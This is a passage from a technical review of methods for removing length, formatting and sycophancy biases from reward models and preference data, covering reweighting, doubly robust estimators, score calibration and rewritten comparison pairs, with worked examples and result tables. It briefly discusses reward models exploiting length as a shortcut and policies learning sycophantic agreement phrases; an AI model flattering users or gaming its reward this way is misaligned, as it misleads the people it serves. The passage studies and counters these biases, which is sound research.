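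Lin and colleagues built a doubly robust method for language models on their single-text data. When a platform assigns texts at random, the propensities are known, so the estimate is unbiased even if the outcome model is poor. Developers can therefore train the outcome model, which mainly reduces random error, on large confounded datasets.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to preference pairs. A preference model, which predicts which of two responses annotators would choose, replaces g, and the propensity comes from the reference policy, the language model that wrote the responses in the data. The method uses the preference model to estimate how often annotators would prefer fresh responses from the new language model to those in the dataset, then corrects that estimate with the weighted errors on the labelled pairs.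 The estimate stays accurate if either the preference model or the reference policy is right, and the method doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap the largest weights to keep training stable.

The exposure in both methods is the whole text, so neither separates length from the rest of a response. One could write a doubly robust estimator for length alone, as in the example above, but its two models would use the same measured covariates, so a confounder missing from the data would bias both. The estimator would also still estimate the annotators' actual preferences. With ample data and either model correct, it would converge on 67.5% for these 1,000 pairs, which is how often these annotators would choose the longer response if length were unrelated to quality.

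## The case for reweighting the data

Supporters of reweighting argue that much of a reward model's bias comes from how developers gather the data. The training examples are an unrepresentative sample of the ones that matter, even if people judge each response sensibly and the loss function is sound. If developers know how the sample became unrepresentative, they can correct for this by weighting each example, without new labels or changes to the network.

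The mathematical part of the case is short. Suppose a developer wants the average loss over N responses but has labels for only some of them. Let Oᵢ be 1 if response i has a label and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be its probability of getting one, and let ℓᵢ be its loss. The weighted loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ Oᵢ · ℓᵢ / pᵢ.

On average Oᵢ equals pᵢ, so each response contributes ℓᵢ on average, as it would if it were certain to be labelled. Statisticians call such a loss *unbiased*. This result requires every pᵢ to be correct and the previous section's assumptions of overlap and no unmeasured confounding to hold for labelling, but it doesn't require a theory of what makes a response good.

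Weighting can completely remove a length bias that comes from selection. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 long answers and 500 short ones, and half of each group responds to factual questions and half to casual ones. Users like 80% of the factual answers and 40% of the casual ones, regardless of length. They rate half of the long factual answers, because they have had to read those closely, and a tenth of all the others.

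| Answers | Number | Users who like them | Ratings | Positive ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, factual | 250 | 80% | 125 | 100 | 2 |
| Short, factual | 250 | 80% | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Long, casual | 250 | 40% | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Short, casual | 250 | 40% | 25 | 10 | 10 |

In the raw ratings, 73% of long answers get a positive rating (110 of 150), compared with 60% of short ones (30 of 50). After weighting, both figures are 60% (300 of 500), which is the true rate. Nobody had to relabel anything or decide how much length should count.

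The method is well established in recommender systems, where a shop can record a click only on a product that the customer saw. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that training on such records without weights amounts to assuming that every customer saw every product. It also raises the familiar objection that very small propensities produce weights large enough to dominate the estimate.

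Four papers adapt the argument to language models. Three weight by the text of the response, and one weights by the chance that a user gives feedback. None uses length, formatting or agreement as the exposure, although *Patterning in Practice* includes a set of length-based weights that a later section covers.

### Causal preference optimization

Lin and colleagues call their method for single rated texts causal preference optimization. It trains the language model directly, without a reward model, to maximise the average rating that readers would give if each of them read a random text from the new model. Write P_f(x) for the probability that the new model f writes text x, P_R(x) for the probability that the experiment assigns x to a reader, and Yᵢ for the rating of text Xᵢ. The estimate from n ratings is

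V(f) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [P_f(Xᵢ) / P_R(Xᵢ)] · Yᵢ.

Text x appears in the data with probability P_R(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves the text's average rating multiplied by how often f produces that text. This works if the experimenters assign texts to readers at random and could have assigned any text that f produces. When each reader gets one of n texts with equal chance, P_R is 1/n, so it doesn't have to be estimated with a propensity model that could be wrong.

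Variance is the obvious worry. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small changes compound. If the new model makes each word of a 100-word text 5% more likely, the weight of that text grows 131-fold, and a handful of texts can end up deciding the estimate. Lin and colleagues respond with a doubly robust version:

V(f) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [P_f(Xᵢ) / P_R(Xᵢ)] · (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ)) + (1/m) Σⱼ [P_f(X′ⱼ) / P₀(X′ⱼ)] · g(X′ⱼ).

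Here g is a model that predicts ratings, and the X′ⱼ are m unrated texts sampled from a fixed language model's distribution P₀. The weights on the real ratings now multiply only the prediction errors. The second sum also has weights, but unrated texts are easy to generate, so m can be very large. The variance falls if m is much larger than n and g predicts ratings better than a constant would.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two datasets. One contained Reddit and Gab comments that annotators had labeled as hateful or not. The other contained short texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests, whose readers then rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On hate speech, the doubly robust version beat both ordinary fine-tuning and a method that used only predicted ratings, which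 is mathematically equivalent to RLHF in this setting. On the Hong Kong texts, the plain version beat the other three methods. Lin and colleagues suspect that these ratings are so hard to predict that g added noise, so their solution to the variance problem seems to depend on predictable outcomes.

The doubly robust method did pass a harsh test of confounding. The team reversed the sign of every Hong Kong rating before training g, so that g predicted low ratings for the texts readers had found most persuasive. The method based on predicted ratings alone became significantly worse, while the doubly robust one did not. However, all these comparisons are noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators agreed with each other at 0.17 and with GPT-4 at 0.22.

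The experiments also depart from the theorem. Instead of the known assignment probabilities, the team used estimates from a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the texts, because the frequencies in a sample can differ by chance from the design. This is common in statistics, but it makes unbiasedness depend once again on a model being right. Taken literally, the overlap condition also fails, because a language model can write more texts than any finite experiment can contain. Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter in practice, particularly after fine-tuning on similar texts.

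Neither dataset tests a surface cue such as length or formatting.

### Doubly robust alignment on preference pairs

Lin and colleagues left preference pairs to future work, and Xu and colleagues took them up. Their method estimates the probability that a response from the new model π would beat one from the reference policy π₀. The text is again the exposure, with weights

w(y) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

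Let Z be 1 if annotators chose y₁ and 0 if they chose y₂, and let g(y, y′) be a preference model's predicted probability that y beats y′. Each labelled pair contributes

½ · [g(π, y₁) + g(π, y₂)] + ½ · [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [Z − g(y₁, y₂)],

where g(π, y) is the average prediction for fresh responses from π against y. The first half is a pure prediction and the second half corrects it. Suppose the preference model gives both responses an even chance, and π writes y₁ twice as often as the reference policy did and y₂ half as often. If annotators chose y₁, the correction is ½ × 1.5 × 0.5, or +0.375. If they chose y₂, it is −0.375.

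Xu and colleagues prove that this formula's bias depends on the product of two errors, one in the preference model and one in the reference policy. If each is off by 10%, the product is 1%. The corresponding bounds for the usual methods include one error in full, the reward model's for PPO and the reference policy's for DPO. If the preference model is good, wrong propensities therefore cause less bias here than in plain inverse weighting.

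Xu and colleagues checked this on movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the annotator so they knew the true answer. The trained model beat the reference policy with probability 0.681. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy wrong by using the base model from before fine-tuning. Across 500 simulations, the estimate stayed fairly accurate when only one of the two was wrong. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely shrank beyond 800 pairs.

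The method also trained better models for summarising Reddit posts when GPT-4o was the judge, winning between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. In dialogue, the results depended on the preference model. A version with the Bradley–Terry model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly tied with DPO, while one with a more flexible preference model did best.

As for variance, the theory assumes that π/π₀ stays below some constant. The team caps large weights, which brings back some of the bias, because a response that should get a weight of 20 but gets 5 is underrepresented.

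Even a correct preference model includes any preference the annotators have for longer answers. The paper's only check involving length is a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. It was within 2.5 points of the ordinary win rate for seven of the eight methods compared. Length is therefore unlikely to explain most of their wins over the starting model, but the check doesn't show whether the weights reduced a length bias in the training data.

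### Clicks, upvotes and noisy labels

Wang, Pan and colleagues study the case closest to the example with 1,000 ratings. They train on clicks, copies and upvotes, which cost far less than paid annotation. They weight the data to account for how likely each response was to get feedback, and also correct for mistakes in the feedback, such as accidental upvotes, by modelling how these errors arise.

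A standard correction of this sort works as follows. Let a be the probability that a response deserving a positive label gets a negative one, and b the probability of the opposite mistake. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses under a positive and a negative label, each observed positive label gets the loss

[(1 − b) · ℓ₁ − a · ℓ₀] / (1 − a − b)

in place of ℓ₁. For an observed negative label, we exchange a with b and ℓ₁ with ℓ₀. The mistakes then cancel on average, and the expected loss is the one that clean labels would have given.

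This second correction could in principle correct a length bias that weights do not. If the true label for each of the previous section's 1,000 preference pairs is whether the longer response is better, the annotators' error rates are a = 0.05 and b = 0.40. The correction then lowers the longer response's share of wins from 78.5% to (0.785 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.45) = 70%, which is how often it really is better.

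But if we know only that annotators err in 15.5% of pairs overall, and use that figure for both a and b, the corrected share becomes (0.785 − 0.155) / (1 − 0.31), or 91%. The correction makes the length bias much worse because it assumes that annotators were as likely to err against the longer response as in favour of it. To remove a length bias this way, we need to know how the error rate varies with length, and that requires at least some labels we can trust.

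Wang, Pan and colleagues report improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. Both are safety benchmarks, so these results provide no evidence about length, formatting or sycophancy.

Another objection to the method is that nobody knows the true probability that a user will click. The copy-button study from the previous section, a follow-up by Wang, Yang and colleagues, shows how badly plain weighting can perform in this setting. The team took three datasets with explicit ratings, simulated which satisfied users would leave feedback, and hid the rest. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model predicted (R², where 1 is perfect).

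| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Their method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse weighting halved R² on HelpSteer and helped only slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF. The doubly robust version was worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. Wang, Yang and colleagues explain that these methods were made for explicit ratings, and that using them here means treating every silent user as dissatisfied. Their method avoids this by estimating each silent user's chance of being satisfied, as in the copy-button example. Better weights alone would not have been enough, since R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.68 or lower when they switched off either that part or the part that estimates who tends to give feedback.

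The gain over no correction also shrinks as feedback becomes more common. On UltraFeedback, the gain in R² was about 0.65 when a tenth of satisfied users left feedback and about 0.10 when nine tenths did.

All the reward models in that table are small networks trained on top of FsfairX, which strongly preferred bold text in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They were therefore well suited to a test for changes in formatting bias, but the team measured only their accuracy and the safety of the language models trained with them.

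### Combining human and AI labels

When a language model labels most of the pairs, a small set of human labels can supply the trusted comparison that the noise correction lacked. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, ask the AI judge to label the human-labelled pairs as well, so that each of those pairs has two labels. Their main method, debiased DPO, then minimises

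average over AI-labelled pairs of ℓ(AI label) − average over human-labelled pairs of w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)],

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss. If the judge and the human agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. If they disagree, it works out to the implicit reward of the human's choice minus that of the other response, and training pushes this difference up.

The weight w corrects for differences between the text of the human-labelled pairs and that of the AI-labelled pairs. The human-labelled pairs may come from an old public dataset and the AI-labelled pairs from the developer's own model. In that case, w is the probability that the developer's model would write both responses in a pair, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled pairs would. Xia and colleagues estimate this ratio with a classifier that learns to tell the two sources apart.

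Suppose the judge picks the longer response in 78.5% of pairs and humans pick it in 70% of similar pairs. The correction subtracts the 8.5-point difference without the developer having to identify length as the problem, and it would do the same for lists or flattery. This is the strongest argument in any of the four papers for removing surface cues, but it depends on the second set of labels rather than on the weights. The correction can also remove only the judge's excess preference for a cue, so any preference that humans share stays in the data.

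The summarisation experiment includes a direct test of length bias. Xia and colleagues adjusted an AI judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to prefer longer summaries, after which it agreed with the target labels 63.1% of the time. The target labels stood in for human labels. They came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and covered 20% of the data. Two judges then compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries on 5,888 held-out posts.

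| Training | Win rate, Haiku as judge | Win rate, GPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed labels | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Debiased DPO, all weights set to 1 | 74.0% | 73.6% |
| Debiased DPO, estimated weights | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| DPO on target labels only | 81.6% | 77.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. With Haiku as judge, the method gains 2.8 points over ordinary DPO, a little over a quarter of the gain from using clean labels throughout. About 2.2 points of this come from comparing the two sets of labels. The weights add the other 0.6, which is within the margin of error. More target labels help, but the method still gains 2.4 points with 5% target labels.

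A classifier's estimate of w may be poor. Xia and colleagues address this with a bound that multiplies the error in the weights by the square root of the rate at which the judge and the humans disagree. That factor is 0.22 if they disagree on 5% of pairs, but it was 0.61 in the length experiment, where they disagreed on 37%. The bound therefore gives the least protection against poor weights where the judge is most biased.

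Variance is a concern here too. The paper's second method, which drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, clips its weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. This leaves little room for correction, since no pair can count even twice as much as another. But when the team widened the range to between 0.7 and 1.43, win rates fell by about one point with Haiku as judge and 1.6 with GPT.

The paper's other experiments biased the judge toward the first response listed, or toward text it would have been likely to write itself. Debiased DPO improved on ordinary DPO in both, but neither experiment involved formatting or sycophancy. Even for length, the main results are win rates rather than word counts. They show that the trained models moved closer to Haiku's preferences, which may include a preference for longer summaries, but not how much of the injected length bias remains.

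## The case for adjusting the reward model instead

In the example of 1,000 preference pairs, the longer response won 67.5% of the time even after reweighting, because the labels still reflected the annotators' preference for length. Other methods leave the data unchanged and correct the reward model's score instead. If the score is the sum of a part for quality and a part for length, developers can estimate the length part and subtract it.

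The same 1,000 pairs show how this could work. Annotators chose the longer response 95% of the time when it was better and 40% of the time when it was worse. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model gives a bonus q to the better response and a bonus b to the longer one. It fits both figures exactly if

q + b = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and b − q = log(0.40/0.60) = −0.41,

which makes b = 1.27 and q = 1.67. With b deleted, the better response has an 84% chance of winning whether it is the longer or the shorter one. Input weights can't achieve this, because a model with the same two bonuses would still learn b = 1.27 from the weighted pairs.

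Adjusting the reward model also avoids the variance that weights add. Every pair counts once, whereas weighting made one unusual pair count 10.5 times in the earlier example with length gaps. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists high variance and instability as a drawback of the weights that Lin and colleagues use. The estimated length bonus is also easy to inspect. Here, the annotators value being longer about three quarters as much as being better, and a developer who thinks length deserves some of that bonus can remove only part of it.

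However, the example treats quality as known. Real methods have to separate length from quality without knowing the quality, which causes most of their difficulties.

### Adjusting for context

Le and colleagues adjust for the context in which a preference pair arose. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the context is the task. Some people asked for help and judged the answers by helpfulness, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and judged by harmlessness. In the Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP), the context is one of 18 Reddit forums. The method rests on *backdoor adjustment*, which estimates the preference separately in each context u and then averages over contexts in fixed proportions:

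P(y₁ preferred | do(x, y₁, y₂)) = Σᵤ P(y₁ preferred | x, y₁, y₂, u) · P(u).

The "do" means that someone sets the prompt and responses from outside, so they no longer carry information about the context. Suppose annotators prefer a detailed answer to a cautious one 80% of the time in the helpfulness task and 20% of the time in the harmlessness task, and three quarters of such pairs come from the helpfulness task. The detailed answer wins 65% of the time in the raw data, but 50% after an adjustment that weights the two tasks equally.

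To train a language model, Le and colleagues write a context into the prompt and average the DPO loss over K contexts:

loss = −(1/K) Σₖ log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x, uₖ)/π₀(y⁺ | x, uₖ)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x, uₖ)/π₀(y⁻ | x, uₖ))).

They use both tasks for HH-RLHF and a random four of the 18 forums for SHP.

This loss doesn't make the adjustment in the formula above, because it attaches each label to every sampled context, including contexts in which nobody gave that label. In the example, the detailed answer would win 65% of the time under both tasks in the training data. With enough data, the model would predict 65% for each task, so the average would also be 65%, just as in ordinary DPO. Any gain over DPO would therefore have to come from something else, perhaps the variety that the inserted labels add to the prompts. To get 50%, we would have to train on each pair with its own context and average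 over contexts afterwards. Even that would be difficult on SHP, where each prompt comes from one forum and has no labels from the other 17.

Le and colleagues report gains. They measured how often each model's implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one, and compared their method with DPO and with β-DPO, a variant that adjusts β during training.

| Data | Model | DPO | β-DPO | Causal DPO | Gain over DPO, in pairs out of 256 |
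|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 15 |
| SHP | TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.5% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 8 |
| SHP | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 55.9% | 64.5% | 15 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 53.1% | 58.2% | 2 |
| HH-RLHF | TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 59.0% | 62.9% | 7 |

Le and colleagues don't state the size of the test set, so the last column uses an inferred size of 256 pairs. All two dozen accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/256. With 512 pairs, some would almost certainly have been odd multiples of 1/512.

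On 256 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Both methods were probably tested on the same pairs, so the uncertainty of a gain depends on how often their choices differed. If they differed on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of the gain would be 8 pairs, and even the largest gains would be just under two standard errors. All six gains are positive, but the three models on each dataset presumably share a test set, so this is weaker evidence than six independent gains would be.

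The trained models' win rates depend heavily on which model is the judge. For Qwen2.5-3B on SHP, causal DPO beat DPO by 0.5 points with one judge and by 14 points with another.

The experiments neither adjusted for nor measured length or formatting, so these gains aren't evidence about either, whatever their cause. The task and the forum are also the same for both responses in a pair, so they can't explain why one is longer than the other.

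Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, corrects the outcome before training starts. The data in this case are business records, such as how often people clicked on a headline. The method, DeconfoundLM, assumes that

outcome = g(text) + h(confounders) + noise,

then estimates h and trains on what remains after subtracting it. Loghmani estimates h with an *instrumental variable*, something that shifts the confounder but affects the outcome in no other way.

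Loghmani tested this on sports headlines with simulated scores that rose with the headline's positive sentiment and the team's popularity. In the harder of two versions, positive sentiment was correlated with less popular teams so strongly that more positive headlines no longer scored higher. Reinforcement learning on the raw scores produced headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, barely above the base model's 0.45. Adding popularity as an input to the reward model raised the average to only 0.52 at best. Subtracting the estimated effect of popularity raised it to 0.85, close to the 0.88 from training on the true sentiment with added noise.

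The simulation follows the assumed formula exactly, so this was a favourable test. To apply the method to length, we would need an instrument that changes response length without otherwise changing quality. An instruction to write more probably wouldn't qualify, because it tends to add content as well as words.

### Fitting a curve from length to score

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model. They assume that each score is a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve of score against length for a set of responses, then subtract the curve's value from each score. They fit the curve with locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives nearby points the most influence. The procedure needs no labels or retraining and takes 30 seconds on a single processor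 for 300,000 responses.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to 33 reward models on RewardBench. The average strength of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on average, or by 3.1 when they first applied a fixed penalty per character. However, always picking the shorter response is 60% accurate on that benchmark, which gives an advantage to a method that shifts scores in favor of shorter responses.

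Their experiments with DPO are more convincing. They used original and calibrated scores to label preference pairs, trained language models on the labels, and tested them on eight benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 62.7 before DPO. Training with FsfairX's original scores lowered this to 60.5, while the calibrated scores lowered it only to 61.9. These benchmarks mostly have right and wrong answers, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the difference. Calibration also shortened the average AlpacaEval response from 2,404 characters to 1,867. The same approach works for formatting if we count headers, lists and bold passages instead of characters, and doing so raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.9 points.

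*Bias fitting* moves the curve into training. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, start by training an ordinary reward model, length bias included. They then train a small second network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict the reward model's scores from response length alone. Its loss is minus the correlation between its predictions and the actual scores, so it learns the shape of the length bias. In the final stage, the reward model minimises

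Bradley–Terry loss + |correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions|.

The two networks take turns of eight training steps each, so that the small one can follow the bias as it changes.

The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips. It shows developers where extra words stop raising the reward, which a table of example weights would not. But the curved shape contributes little to the results. When the reward model picked the best of eight responses, the full method had a length-controlled win rate of 72.6%, and a version with a straight line had 71.7%. A polynomial curve did worse than no correction.

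Zhao and colleagues also split about 5,000 test pairs by whether the chosen response was the longer one, which it was in 58% of pairs. They compared their method with a fixed length penalty and with ODIN, a reward model with two output heads. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other not to, and developers then use only the second.

| Reward model (Qwen2.5-7B) | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
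|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Bias fitting reduces the gap between the last two columns from 24 points to 8, and on another base model, Gemma2-9B, from 33 points to 3. Out of every 100 pairs, the corrected Qwen model gets about four more right where annotators chose the shorter response and about four more wrong where they chose the longer one, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Zhao and colleagues say the model has stopped using length as a shortcut. But the labels reflect both the annotators' taste for length and their judgement of quality, so we can't tell from the accuracies alone how many of the four lost pairs the original model got right only by using length.

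### Matching scores across levels of a cue

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define a score as free of length bias if it is *counterfactually invariant* to length, meaning that it would stay the same if only the length changed. Testing this directly requires two versions of each response, so they enforce a consequence of invariance that can be measured in ordinary data. Under their causal diagram, an invariant score is statistically independent of length, so long and short responses should have the same distribution of scores.

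They sort responses into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′).

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. To compute it, we take a large family of smooth functions, average each function over the scores in each of the two bins, and square the largest difference between the two bins' averages. The family includes curved functions, so the penalty reacts to differences in the spread and shape of the scores as well as in their average.

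Independence doesn't guarantee invariance, because a reward model could satisfy the independence condition while rewarding length too much on some topics and too little on others. Outside their diagram, invariance doesn't guarantee independence either. If stronger language models write responses that are both longer and more accurate, a score that measured only accuracy would be higher on average for long responses, and the penalty would make it a worse measure of accuracy.

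Wang, Zhao and colleagues also test a *conditional* version, which compares chosen responses only with other chosen ones and rejected responses only with other rejected ones. Long responses can then score higher overall if annotators choose them more often. The scores can therefore reflect the link between length and quality, but also the annotators' own preference for length.

For length, they trained reward models on the Alpaca preference data with 10 to 30 bins and various values of λ, then ran PPO against them. Policies trained with either version of the method generally beat the starting model more often than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The comparison was reasonably fair, with 60 runs of the new method and 56 of the baseline. Reward models with a larger λ also ranked shorter responses higher, but we can't tell from that whether the correction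 was the right size.

The sycophancy experiment uses 1,727 partly artificial examples. In each prompt, the user proposes an answer and admits to being unsure. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected response otherwise. After PPO, they generated 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the plain penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

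This is a large reduction in the use of a stock phrase, but only weak evidence about sycophancy. The user's proposed answer is correct in every prompt, so the phrase is always true and the test can't show whether the model would stop agreeing with a user who is wrong. The measure is also lenient, since a prompt with the phrase in 49 of its 50 responses doesn't count.

The 80% figure also lets us work out what the two penalties require. Responses with the phrase are correct 80% of the time, and responses without it 20% of the time. To give both groups the same average score, as the plain penalty requires, the reward model must lower the score for the phrase by 0.6 times as much as it raises it for being correct. It can satisfy the conditional penalty by ignoring the phrase. The conditional penalty suppressed the phrase more, although one would expect the plain penalty to do so, so the theory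 doesn't seem to account for the size of the effect.

The same penalties had mixed effects on accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version reduced the influence of irrelevant topics and raised accuracy to at least 97%. On film reviews that mentioned music, it reduced a measure of bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%.

### Editing the network

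ODIN separates length from quality only in the last layer of the network. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, which changes the activity of neurons deeper in the network. CIRM uses 500 benchmark examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with any of five cues: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. When the reward model scores a response, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median activity. Their activity is then the same for every response, so they can't pass on the cue.

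This treats the neurons as a mediator between the text and the score. In statistics, the *controlled direct effect* is the effect that remains when a mediator is held fixed. Holding these neurons fixed may remove more than the cue if they also respond to other features, and a correlation with length can't show whether they do.

The edit covers 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and fewer than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. When labelling preference pairs, GRM picked the longer response 54.9% of the time before the edit and 51.7% after it. For FsfairX, the share stayed at about 63%. Language models trained on the edited models' labels still improved slightly on most measures, but a lower length bias probably doesn't explain the improvement for FsfairX.

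### Losing quality along with length

Most of these corrections remove whatever goes with length, which can include quality. In the 1,000 pairs, suppose a reward model has learned the two bonuses exactly, 1.67 for being better and 1.27 for being longer. The longer response is better in 70% of pairs and worse in 30%, so its average advantage in score is

1.27 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 1.67 = 1.94.

A curve fitted to length alone can't separate the two sources, so subtracting it removes both. This leaves the model with a bias of 0.67 against length. The better response then has a 73% chance of winning when it is longer and a 91% chance when it is shorter, instead of 84% in both cases.

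Shinoda and colleagues' tests on RM-Bench show how far a correction can overshoot in practice. Style favours the correct response on the Easy split and the wrong one on the Hard split.

| FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length curve subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
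| Neurons edited (CIRM) | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

On FsfairX, Huang and colleagues' length curve turns a 39-point advantage for the stylish response into a 20-point disadvantage without changing overall accuracy. CIRM avoids this reversal mostly because it changes very little. On GRM, however, the length curve nearly eliminated the gap between the Easy and Hard scores, moving them from 86.7% and 45.7% to 69.5% and 67.0%.

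RM-Bench gives correct and incorrect responses the same styles, so a link between length and quality within each prompt can't explain the overshoot on FsfairX. One possible cause is that the curve pools responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. If FsfairX happens to give higher scores to all responses on prompts that call for long answers, this difference will appear in the curve as length bias, and the correction will subtract too much.

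Huang and colleagues anticipate that the correction may be too strong. Their method assumes that longer and shorter responses are equally good on average, whatever their lengths. To handle cases where this is false, they multiply the curve by a constant γ before subtracting it. In the example of 1,000 pairs, γ = 1.27/1.94 = 0.65 would remove exactly the annotators' bias, but we can calculate that number only because we know which responses are better. The best average gain on RewardBench came at γ = 1.4, which suits a benchmark where shorter responses are usually correct but might be a poor choice elsewhere. The developer therefore has to decide or measure separately how much to reward length.

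Zhao and colleagues concede that people often prefer detailed answers and that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Their main defence is that the corrected reward models select better responses. When the reward model chose the best of eight responses, the ordinary win rate rose from 73.8% to 76.4%, even though the selected responses were 15% shorter. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour longer answers, so the correction probably didn't remove more quality than bias in this case. On a more varied dataset drawn from eight sources, the win rate also rose, from 68.7% to 71.7%, with slightly shorter responses. The same correction could still remove more quality on a dataset in which longer responses are more often better.

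A better estimate of the length bonus requires pairs in which length and quality vary separately. Wang, Zhao and colleagues write that counterfactual examples would be ideal for learning an invariant score, but they see no easy way to take a response of length 100 and write the same response at length 50. Because such examples are hard to make, they turned to the penalty on distributions.

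## The case for collecting or writing new comparison pairs

Reweighting changes how much each preference pair counts, but not which responses people compared. If no pair in the data compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one, the weighted loss has no term for that comparison, whatever the weights. An adjusted reward model also has to extrapolate to it. Some researchers therefore add new pairs in which cues such as length vary separately from quality.

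Another advantage of new pairs is that the developer can often set the label when making the pair, so the annotators' preference for length need not carry over. But the developer's label may be wrong.

### Changing length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite responses at a different length. Suppose a reward model prefers a 300-word response A to a 120-word response B. The method then has four steps:

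1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at about the length of B, keeping the content, by cutting filler and repetition. Call the result A′. It can also pad B to the length of A.
2. The reward model compares A′ with B. If its preference reverses in more than half of such comparisons, the original pair counts as length-biased.
3. For a length-biased pair, the training data gain the comparison of A′ with B, with B as the winner.
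4. GPT-4o-mini also writes A″, which is as long as A but has worse content, for example because a detail is missing or wrong. The training data gain A against A″, with A as the winner.

Kim and colleagues started with 699,000 preference pairs and kept those in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They sampled 50,000 of these and generated about 945,000 rewritten pairs. By the test in step 2, 47.4% of the original pairs were length-biased. The final training set had 412,286 pairs.

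The table compares their starting reward model, the same model after training on the new pairs, and ODIN, which has separate outputs for length and quality. The middle column uses only Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response. The last column gives length-adjusted win rates for language models trained against each reward model.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy where a much shorter response won | Length-controlled win rate of the trained language model |
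|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% |

The original reward model preferred the longer response in three quarters of the pairs where that was wrong, and the new data removed this tendency. But 49.3% is close to chance, as is 50.6% on RewardBench. The new model seems to have stopped favouring longer responses without getting much better at recognising quality. The large gain in the last column is therefore surprising. The length adjustment doesn't fully explain it, since the ordinary win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, with responses about half as long.

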